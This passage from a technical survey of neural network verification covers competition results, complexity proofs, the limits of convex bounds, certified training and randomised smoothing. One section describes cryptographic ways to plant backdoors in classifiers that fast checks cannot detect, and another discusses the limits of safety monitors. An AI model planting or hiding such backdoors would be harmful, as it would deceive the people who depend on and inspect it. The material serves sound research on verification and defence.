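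No tool proved any of the 45 road-sign queries. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and the other nine remain open. Most weights in these networks are restricted to 1 and −1, and their activation function jumps between values instead of bending like a ReLU.

Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, because the networks have not changed since 2017. Reluplex needed 110 hours to prove the first property for 41 networks. The competition now limits each query to 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT settled all 186 queries. The first 45 entries in the competition's log appear to be the same property, once for each of the 45 networks, and PyRAT proved each in under three seconds. Graphics processors explain only part of the speedup, since nnenum took 1 to 78 seconds per entry on ordinary processors.

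### How queries get into the competition

These percentages measure success on queries chosen by the benchmarks' proposers, so they don't show how often verifiers would succeed on arbitrary networks. Many proposers leave out queries that are too easy or already have a known answer. For the vision transformers, they removed every picture for which a strong attack found a counterexample and every picture whose robustness a basic linear bound could prove. This makes the benchmark harder for verifiers, but it also means that a tool could get a perfect score by always answering "proved".

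ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues include a warning from the benchmark's proposers that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. The result may be due to a real advance or a bug, and the competition results don't show which. The top two would hold the same places if ACT had not entered this benchmark.

The choice of queries can also make a verifier look worse than it is. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 queries in a benchmark of networks trained to be provable. In tests run beforehand, it had timed out or taken more than 100 seconds on 36 of those queries, but it had timed out on only 5 per cent of the full set of images from which the benchmark's proposer drew the queries.

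Benchmarks enter the main track if at least half of the participants vote for them, so teams have a reason to vote for those their tools can handle. Teams can also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24, though most of the points it missed were on two of those seven, the vision transformers and SoundnessBench. Most developers also tune their tools for the benchmarks, so a tool run with its standard settings on a new network may get worse results.

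### More processors and tighter bounds

A large network can exceed the memory of a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to run α,β-CROWN across two processors. One of them, tensor parallelism, splits each weight matrix between the processors. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, this cut the peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, the method uses interval bounds for some hidden neurons to limit communication between the processors, which keeps the final bounds sound but makes them much looser. For a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, they differed from the usual bounds by as much as 792.

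Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage among processors. The processors assemble each table just before using it and discard the copy afterwards. The bounds are identical to those from a single processor, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks.

The memory saving disappeared during branch and bound, because the verifier then stores separate α slopes for every open case. For the digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Peak memory was 1,537 megabytes on one processor and 1,541 megabytes on each processor when there were two. Dividing the slopes between processors would be the obvious next step, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin have not done it yet.

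Dividing the proof also saves memory. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong) presents CoVeNN, which splits a query into a sequence of smaller ones. CoVeNN proves that the output of one part of the network stays within some set, then relies on that fact when it examines the next part. If a set is too loose, CoVeNN tightens it. In a test with 7 networks and 140 properties, it verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers.

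Other researchers are working on the bounds themselves. Luna, a program by LeCates and Wu, reimplements α-CROWN in C++ so that verifiers not written in Python can use it more easily. On the 2025 competition benchmarks it supports, Luna's bounds were at least as tight as the standard version's, and it was usually faster.

Shmuel and Katz use joint constraints like the one that proves claim B, but only for two or three neurons in one layer. They choose the neurons by adapting a rule for choosing splits, since a neuron worth splitting usually has loose bounds of its own. Two neurons need 4 joint constraints, and three need 20. They added the computation of these constraints to the start of Marabou's search and tested it on 344 local robustness queries about small digit classifiers, with a limit of almost four hours each. Marabou settled 301 queries instead of 202, and the average time for a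 settled query fell from 751 to 619 seconds. On many easy queries, though, the extra step took more time than it saved. When they computed joint constraints throughout the network, Marabou settled only 94 queries, because the constraints took so long to compute.

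## Limits that follow from mathematics

Even the best verifiers of 2026 run out of time on some queries. Faster programs will settle many of these, but several theorems limit what any program can do. How much each theorem matters in practice depends on its assumptions about the network, the method or the property.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. In verification, "yes" means a counterexample exists, and the counterexample itself is the evidence. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.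 Most computer scientists believe no such method exists for NP-complete problems.

The proof starts from a problem known to be NP-complete, 3-SAT, and rewrites it as a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, illustrate the proof with a formula of three clauses:

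(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or x₄)

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network, called gadgets, then do the logic:

not(x) = 1 − x
or(x, y, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)
and(c₁, …, c_m) = c₁ + … + c_m, which has to equal m

The "or" gadget needs its ReLU because two or three of its inputs may be true at once. A plain sum would then be 2 or 3, but the ReLU keeps the output at 1.

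For the second clause, the gadgets give

c₂ = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − x₁) − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

This clause is false only when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1. The ReLU then receives 1, so c₂ is 0. For the other seven assignments of these three variables, it receives 0 or a negative number, so c₂ is 1. The network adds c₁, c₂ and c₃, and the query is whether the sum can reach 3. It does at (0, 0, 1, 0), so that assignment satisfies the formula.

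### Forcing the inputs to 0 or 1

The encoding fails because a network's inputs can be fractions. If every input is ½, every negated input is also ½, so the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and the clause's gadget returns 1. The query would then have a solution for every formula, including unsatisfiable ones.

The encoding therefore needs a gadget that excludes fractions. Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) with a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They thought that this left only inputs within ε of 0 or 1. But the gadget returns 0 at x = ½, so it admits the very input that causes the trouble. Sälzer and Lange, who first wrote about the flaws in the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), use a different gadget:

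bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = |x − ½| − ½

This is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the query requires it to be 0 for every input. Katz and colleagues had also corrected their gadget in a different way in a longer version of their paper.

The other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem belongs to NP, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the input and running the network on it, but they did not show that a suitable input would have a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern, which leaves only a linear problem. Computers can solve linear problems quickly, and any linear problem that has a solution has one that is short to write down.

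Sälzer and Lange also proved that very simple networks are already hard to verify. One hidden layer and one output are enough. For the formula above, with every input between 0 and 1, their network computes

y = |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| + |x₄ − ½|
  − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) − ReLU(x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, for 11 neurons in total. The first line reaches 2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second line subtracts 1 for every false clause. The claim that y stays below 2 is therefore true exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. The problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even when all weights and biases are limited to three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

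A true property of a neural network may have no short proof, even though a false one always has a short counterexample. If every true property had a short proof, in any format that a computer can check quickly, then the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

### From the worst case to practice

Verifying large networks may still be feasible, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest queries of each size, and the queries people care about may be much easier. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve SAT formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. Katz and colleagues made this comparison with SAT when they introduced Reluplex.

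One VNN-COMP benchmark uses the hard encoding itself. It contains 100 random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, written as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Half of them are satisfiable. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright settled all 100 in 2026. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, so these tools must have ruled out most of them without trying them. NNV and n2v found a solution for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved none of the other 50 unsatisfiable. These formulas are tiny by the standards of SAT solvers, so the benchmark shows only that worst-case hardness doesn't prevent tools from solving small formulas.

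Whether the comparison with SAT holds for larger networks depends on their structure. Industrial formulas usually describe circuits or programs that people built from separate parts, and fixing a few variables often determines many others. A fully connected network has no such parts, because every neuron depends on all the neurons in the previous layer, and fixing the state of one neuron usually narrows the possible states of the others only a little.

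Trained networks have a different kind of structure that can make verification easier. When the input region is small, as in the easier VGG-16 queries, few neurons can change state, however large the network is. Having few inputs also helps, because for a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of activation patterns grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, although the degree can be high.

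Experiments by Salman and colleagues show how much the difficulty of verification depends on training. They tested digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, giving an exact solver up to an hour per picture. For a network with ordinary training and ε = 0.05, the solver could establish only that between 53 and 94 per cent of the pictures were misclassified or had an adversarial example in the ball. For a network of the same shape trained to have tight linear bounds, it found the exact figure, 14.45 per cent, even with ε doubled to 0.1. The second network misclassified 4.1 per cent of unaltered pictures, compared with 2.1 per cent for the first. The NP-completeness theorem covers both networks, so it can't explain why the second was easier to verify.

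### What convex bounds cannot prove

Other theorems limit particular methods, however long they run. Salman and colleagues considered verifiers that replace each ReLU with convex constraints on its own input z and its output. If z can take either sign, the tightest such constraints are DeepPoly's upper line and both of its possible lower bounds, 0 and z, which together form a triangle. DeepZ, DeepPoly, CROWN and many others use these constraints or looser ones, so none can give tighter bounds than solving the problem exactly with the triangle constraints. Salman and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to methods that work on the dual problem, a standard reformulation in optimisation. For the example network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the best upper bound these methods can prove is 3, while the true maximum is 2.

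To find out how much this matters, they solved the triangle problem exactly for a range of networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. One network, trained on adversarial examples, had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. At ε = 0.1, a fast approximate method failed to prove correct classification for 71 per cent of the pictures, and the exact triangle solution failed for 62 per cent. An exact solver that worked on the original problem, without the triangle relaxation, proved that at most 34 per cent were misclassified or open to attack. Solving the triangle problem exactly therefore gained little over the fast method.

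The barrier does not apply to verifiers that split into cases, or to those that use more information about each neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it with a tighter relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time. A small example shows how this is possible. The larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 is

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The triangle allows the ReLU to be as large as ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½, so adding x₂ gives an upper limit of 1.5. But the ReLU never exceeds 1 − x₂, because x₁ is at most 1, so the true maximum after adding x₂ is 1. The triangle misses this constraint because it bounds the ReLU using only the difference x₁ − x₂, without the separate values of x₁ and x₂.

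Joint constraints have limits too. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* includes an example that defeats every convex method that works layer by layer, even one that treats all the neurons in a layer together. The first layer maps the square of inputs to a set U of points (u₁, u₂). This set consists of a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two thin spikes that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes

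|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

which is at least 1 everywhere in U. But a convex set that contains both tips must contain the point halfway between them, (1, 1), where the output is 0. No such method can therefore prove that the output is at least ½, although this is true.

Multiplying the output by a large constant makes the error arbitrarily large. Treating several layers together doesn't solve the problem unless the method treats the whole network at once. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100 per cent, there is a network on which such a method fails. The paper also proves that splitting the input set into suitable pieces removes the error, which is why branch and bound can be complete even though its bounds alone are not. The proofs have been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

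Boxes have the strictest limits. The function |x| has a maximum of 1 for x between −1 and 1, but when it is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), boxes give an upper bound of 2, while the triangle gives 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every convex piecewise-linear function of one variable has some ReLU network for which DeepPoly's bounds are exact, but that some of these functions have no network with exact box bounds. With two or more inputs, the triangle is limited too, because no ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs has exact triangle bounds.

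These theorems are about exact bounds, but proving a property requires only bounds tight enough for that property, as with claim A. A method that cannot compute exact bounds may therefore still prove many properties.

### Quantised networks and transformers

Many products run quantised networks, which save memory by storing weights and intermediate values as whole numbers of a few bits. Quantisation does not make verification easy, because the "not" and "or" gadgets already use whole numbers. Inputs that can only be 0 or 1 need no gadget to restrict them to those values. A query can require each clause to equal 1 separately, which avoids sums too large to store in a few bits.

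*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) proves the stronger result that the problem is PSPACE-hard for properties written in a logic of bits. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers believe PSPACE is larger than NP. The result depends on letting the number of bits vary and writing that number compactly. If every number has eight bits, one run of the network is enough to check a counterexample, so the problem is still in NP.

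Transformers, the networks behind large language models, add another difficulty because they read sequences. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether a given transformer accepts any input. They proved that this is undecidable for the idealised transformers theorists usually study, so no program can answer the question correctly for all of them. For transformers with fixed-width arithmetic, they found cases that are decidable but can take exponential time even for a machine that guesses correctly at every step. Bollig covers a similar undecidability result for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next.

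Undecidability requires something unlimited, such as the length of the input or the precision of the arithmetic. A deployed language model has a maximum input length and finite precision, so one could in principle try every input. But with 50,000 possible tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ sequences of 1,000 tokens, far too many to try in practice.

### Backdoors that no fast test can find

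A buyer of a trained network might want a proof that it contains no backdoor, a hidden rule that lets its maker change the output at will. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used cryptography to show that such proofs can be infeasible.

Their first construction adds a digital signature check to any classifier. If part of the input contains a valid signature of the rest, the classifier changes its answer. The maker, who has the secret key, can trigger this by slightly altering almost any input. If the signature scheme is secure, someone who lacks the key and can only run the network has no realistic chance of finding an input on which it differs from the clean version. A buyer who can read the weights may notice the check.

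The second construction applies to a way of training in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer is trained. The maker draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution, which contains the backdoor. Even with all the weights and the training data, telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

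This means that a fast, sound verifier must usually answer "unknown" for an honest network of this kind, even if the network is robust. The verifier can't prove the backdoored network robust, because a small change to the input can alter that network's answer. If it could prove the honest network robust, its results would distinguish the two networks, which contradicts the assumption.

This argument doesn't apply to a slow, complete verifier if the network is small enough for it to finish. The buyer can also avoid the problem by choosing the random numbers. The theorem rules out a fast inspection that works for every network from an untrusted maker, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks contain backdoors or that nobody can prove a given network robust.

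### Rice's theorem and the NIST proof

The broadest argument against proving AI systems safe relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

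Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints a forbidden word. For any program P, we could build a new program that runs P silently and prints the forbidden word only if P finishes. Checking the new program would then show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in all cases, so no such checker can exist.

The proof of Rice's theorem relies on programs that might run forever. A feed-forward network always finishes after its last layer, so the theorem does not apply to it and does not rule out a complete verifier for ReLU networks. The theorem is more relevant to an AI agent that can write and run programs, if its memory is treated as unlimited. Even then, it rules out only a checker that is right about all programs. Engineers have proved compilers and operating-system kernels correct because they needed a proof for only one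 program and could write that program in a way that made a proof possible.

In June, the US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a related result, a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. NIST presents the proof as support for a security model in which developers continuously monitor and update AI systems. Gödel showed in 1931 that if a list of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic, and could be written out by a program, then some true statement cannot be proved from it. Adding that statement as an axiom leaves another true statement unprovable. The counterpart in security would be that any fixed set of safeguards leaves some case uncovered, and adding a safeguard for that case leaves another uncovered.

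Suppose a screening program F is sound, meaning that it approves a program only if that program never leaks a secret. Let D be a program that runs F on D itself and leaks the secret if and only if F approves. F cannot approve D, because D would then leak. D therefore never leaks, but F still doesn't approve it. The same construction works against any sound screening program, so each one fails to approve some harmless program.

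But if F is sound, the last step proves that D is harmless. F can't produce this proof, but a person or another program can. Gödel-style arguments like this show that no single fixed method can cover every system, but they don't settle whether a particular system has a proof.

These limits are also only a partial argument for monitoring. A monitor is a program too, and no fixed monitor will detect every kind of harm. Monitoring is much easier than proof because a monitor has to check only what a system actually does, not everything it could do. But a monitor may detect harm only after the harm has begun.

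## Networks trained to be provable, and statistical guarantees

When a network is too hard to verify, developers can sometimes use one that is easier to prove things about. Certified training chooses the weights so that a verifier's bounds on the network are tight. Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier around an existing network and uses random samples to estimate how robust the new classifier is.

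### Training on worst-case bounds

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network prefers a wrong class. For a classifier with outputs f₁, f₂ and so on, and correct class c, the usual loss is

L(x) = log(1 + Σ exp(fᵢ(x) − f_c(x))),  summed over every class i except c

A robust network needs a low loss everywhere in the ball B(x, ε) around a training picture x, so ideally training would reduce the largest loss in the ball. Finding that value exactly is about as hard as verifying the network, and training would need it repeatedly for every picture. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) describes the two usual substitutes. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input an attack finds, which may underestimate the largest loss, while certified training uses a guaranteed upper bound, which may overestimate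 it.

The simplest guaranteed bounds are boxes. They give a lower limit mᵢ on the margin f_c − fᵢ over the whole ball, and the interval-bound loss is

L_box(x) = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

If L_box is below log 2, or about 0.69, every mᵢ is positive and the boxes alone prove the network robust at x.

The example network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows how far apart the losses can be. Suppose a classifier outputs 2.5 for the first class and y for the second, and the first class is correct throughout the square. The margin is then 2.5 − y.

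| How the loss is computed | Largest y found | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack stuck at (−0.5, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| True worst case | 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Boxes | 4 | −1.5 | 1.70 |

When an attack gets stuck, training has almost nothing to correct. Boxes have the opposite fault, producing a high loss even when the classifier is already robust. Training then changes the weights to make the boxes fit more closely, even if the network becomes less accurate. In the first layer, for example, the box around a neuron's input extends ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) on either side of its centre, where w₁, w₂ and so on are the neuron's weights. Smaller weights make the box tighter but also restrict what the network can compute.

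### Why looser bounds can train better

In experiments, boxes have worked better for training than DeepPoly's bounds, even though DeepPoly's are usually much tighter. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) writes that the loosest bounds succeed because they are smoother and more continuous.

DeepPoly's rule for a ReLU is discontinuous. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between −1 and u. When u rises above 1, DeepPoly switches its lower bound on the output from 0 to z, which can be as low as −1. A tiny change in a weight can therefore move the lower limit from 0 to −1. Training follows the gradient, which does not reflect this jump. The limits of a box, by contrast, change gradually with the weights.

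A second explanation is that training with boxes produces a network that boxes fit better. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite evidence that training with boxes has this effect and training with other bounds does not. Boxes are loose on most networks, but this explanation depends on how loose they are on a network whose weights have adapted to them.

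Neither explanation implies that tight bounds are inherently bad for training. De Palma cites recent work suggesting that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more functions, and attempts to make those bounds easier to optimise.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

Training on boxes alone restricts the network too much, so most recent methods combine boxes with attacks. MTL-IBP, which *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) introduced, takes a weighted average:

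L_mix = (1 − w) · L_attack + w · L_box,  with w between 0 and 1

In the example above, w = 0.5 gives 0.89 and w = 0.01 gives 0.095. The second value is below the true worst-case loss of 0.47, so L_mix is not a guaranteed bound. The final proof is still valid, because a sound verifier checks the finished network regardless of how it was trained.

SABR, another method, computes boxes only for a small region around an input that an attack has found. This makes the boxes tighter but leaves out most of the ball.

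The best weight on the box loss can be very small. Melis and colleagues tried eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05 in their own mixed loss, on photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered the weight, the network classified more photographs correctly and withstood more attacks. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but below a certain weight it fell steeply, because the verifier could no longer prove much about the network.

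### Certified accuracy in 2026

The VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark on certified training uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP. According to Ladner and colleagues, the standard-width network for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) at ε = 2/255 has a standard accuracy of 83.54 per cent and a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent. At ε = 8/255, the figures are 57.19 and 35.49 per cent.

The next table compares these networks with others that Melis and colleagues list. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The figures for boxes alone and for the earlier MTL-IBP networks come from *CTBENCH* (2024), which retrained older methods using shared code. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss with a term that rewards the network for matching the outputs of an adversarially trained "teacher".

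| | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes alone | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| MTL-IBP, 2024 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| MTL-IBP, VNN-COMP 2026 | 83.5 / 66.0 | 57.2 / 35.5 | 41.2 / 27.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

Mixed losses have improved both accuracies a great deal at the smaller radii, but the certified accuracy of ReLU networks has hardly improved at 8/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reached the same conclusion after retuning each method with 300 trials on each benchmark. They found that training on boxes alone still gave some of the best combinations of the two accuracies at 8/255.

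SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, but it isn't a ReLU network. Its design guarantees that changing every input number by at most ε changes each output by at most ε. If the winning output leads by more than 2ε, no such change can alter the class, so running the network once is enough for a proof. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

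Verification is still slow for the networks trained with mixed losses. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 queries about the six benchmark networks unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to almost 35 days of computing. The unsolved queries also make it hard to compare networks. At ε = 2/255, a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of only 60.28 per cent, but 14.33 per cent of its queries are unsolved, compared with 6.58 per cent for the standard version. Its true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 74.6 per cent, while the standard version's is at most 72.6 per cent. The wider network may be more robust even though its certified accuracy is lower.

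At 8/255, by contrast, faster verifiers would help very little, because only 1.34 per cent of the standard network's queries are undecided. The network misclassifies about 43 per cent of the pictures even without a perturbation, and at least another 20 per cent have a counterexample in the ball.

### What accuracy is given up

Ordinary training produces classifiers that get more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs right. The standard-width benchmark networks are at least 11 percentage points worse at ε = 2/255 and at least 37 points worse at 8/255. Part of this gap arises because the best ordinary classifiers are much larger.

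De Palma provides a fairer comparison, although with adversarial rather than ordinary training. Both networks in each pair below have the same seven-layer design. The third column gives the share of pictures on which the network withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Certified accuracy covers only the first 500 test pictures because verifying the adversarially trained networks takes so long.

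| ε | Training | Standard accuracy | Withstood AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

Certified training lowered standard accuracy by 7 points at the smaller radius and 23 at the larger, but verification then left much less uncertainty about robustness. At 2/255, the certified network's robust accuracy is between roughly 64 and 71 per cent, while the adversarially trained network's could be anywhere from about 1 to 73 per cent.

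The loss of standard accuracy depends heavily on the task. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, the network trained by Melis and colleagues scored only 0.6 points below its adversarially trained teacher in standard accuracy, and reached a certified accuracy of 93.98 per cent.

Published figures probably make certified training look somewhat better than it is. Researchers commonly choose the training settings that do best on the test images, which are meant to measure performance on unseen images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate images, the combinations of standard and certified accuracy were always worse.

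Certified accuracy is also an average over test pictures, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the next picture a camera takes. Someone would have to run the verifier again for that picture, and De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to do this in real time. Kaulen and colleagues want the field to aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of allowing ever longer time limits. In one of their experiments, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP from 1,311 to 208 hours without changing which trade-offs came out best.

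### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of bounding a large network by never looking inside it. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for it. Given any classifier f, they define a new classifier g. To classify a picture x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer. Formally,

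g(x) = the class c for which f(x + e) = c is most probable

where e is Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel independently by a random amount with standard deviation σ.

A small change to x barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a class that wins by a large majority must still win after the change. To make this precise, let p be the probability that f returns the winning class c, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal random number is less than t. The inverse function gives Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns c for every input closer to x than

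R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The proof looks for the worst possible f:

1. Suppose an attacker moves x by a distance r in some direction. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it.
2. We know only that f returns c on a share p of the old cloud. The attack does the most damage if those points are the ones that become rarest in the new cloud.
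3. How much rarer a point becomes depends only on its position along the direction of the attack. The worst f therefore returns c on one side of a flat boundary and another class on the other side, with the attacker moving straight towards the boundary.
4. For the boundary to leave a share p of the old cloud on c's side, it must be at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x.
5. After the move, c's share of the cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This exceeds one half exactly when r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

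With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. A move of length 1 would reduce the share from 99 to about 63 per cent in the worst case, which is still a majority. If p is all we know, we can't guarantee a larger radius, because the f with the flat boundary changes its answer just beyond R.

### From a probability to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate has to use an estimate from samples. To be safe, one replaces p with a lower limit that is wrong with only a small, chosen probability. Suppose the noisy copies number 100,000, the permitted error rate is 0.001 and all the copies agree. The lower limit is the value of p at which such perfect agreement would have a probability of 0.001:

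p^100,000 = 0.001,  so p ≈ 0.99993 and R ≈ 3.8σ

At this error rate, 100,000 samples cannot certify a larger radius, and a million would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is just under 1.15, compared with 1.16 if p were known to be exactly 0.99.

A larger radius thus requires more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, which has full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier had a standard accuracy of 67 per cent and a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at radius 0.5. With σ = 0.5, standard accuracy was 57 per cent and certified accuracy was 37 per cent at radius 1. With σ = 1, standard accuracy was 44 per cent and certified accuracy was 12 per cent at radius 3. In 2019 no other certified defence worked on ImageNet at full resolution.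 On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 can turn one colour value from black to full brightness, or alter 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

### What a smoothing certificate guarantees

A certificate from smoothing applies to g, not to the original network f, which may still have adversarial examples right next to x. Unlike a sound verifier's proof, the certificate can also be wrong. At an error rate of 0.001, up to one in every thousand certificates may be false on average. Each certificate in the example above also takes 100,000 runs of the network, or 100 seconds at a thousand runs per second. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) proposes choosing the number of samples separately for each input to reduce the number of runs, because cutting the number equally for all inputs shrinks some radii too much.

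But the guarantee still covers every change within the radius, including one that an attacker chooses. Chance enters only through the samples used to estimate p. The guarantee is much stronger than a claim that most inputs in a region are safe, because an attacker can choose one of the unsafe inputs, even if there are only a few. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) call this weaker kind of result quantitative verification in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*.

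Some entrants in VNN-COMP 2026 also gave weaker guarantees than proofs. For networks too large for its exact methods, NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox searches for a network's extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if the extremes it finds satisfy it. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", since the search may miss the true extreme.

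### Objections to smoothing

Critics argue that a fixed Euclidean radius becomes less useful as pictures grow. If every colour value may change by ε, the Euclidean length of the change can reach ε√d, where d is the number of values. A full-size ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so changing each by one brightness step out of 255 gives a length of about 1.5, and changing each by eight steps gives 12.2. Certifying that radius from 100,000 samples would require noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

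Cohen and colleagues reply that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Suppose a picture becomes four times as wide and four times as high, so that 16 pixels show what one pixel showed before. Averaging each group of 16 reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ can be four times as large without hiding more of the content. The certified radius then also grows by a factor of four, as does √d. This argument works when the extra pixels repeat the same information, but not when they add detail that the classifier needs. Researchers were still working on the problem five years later, in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024).

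At small ε, smoothing compares well even on the measure that verifiers use. A Euclidean ball of radius 3 around a full-size picture contains every picture in which each value differs by at most one step, or 1/255. The 12 per cent accuracy that Cohen and colleagues certified at radius 3 therefore implies a certified accuracy of at least 12 per cent at ε = 1/255. De Palma's best deterministic result at that ε was 14.1 per cent, on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The comparison is rough because the picture sizes differ.

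The error rate of a statistical guarantee is easy to reduce, which weakens another objection, that a safety argument should not depend on luck. With 100,000 samples in full agreement, cutting the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Deterministic proofs also carry some risk in practice, because the programs that produce them can contain bugs, and nobody can state the probability of a bug as precisely.

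## From a verified network to a working system

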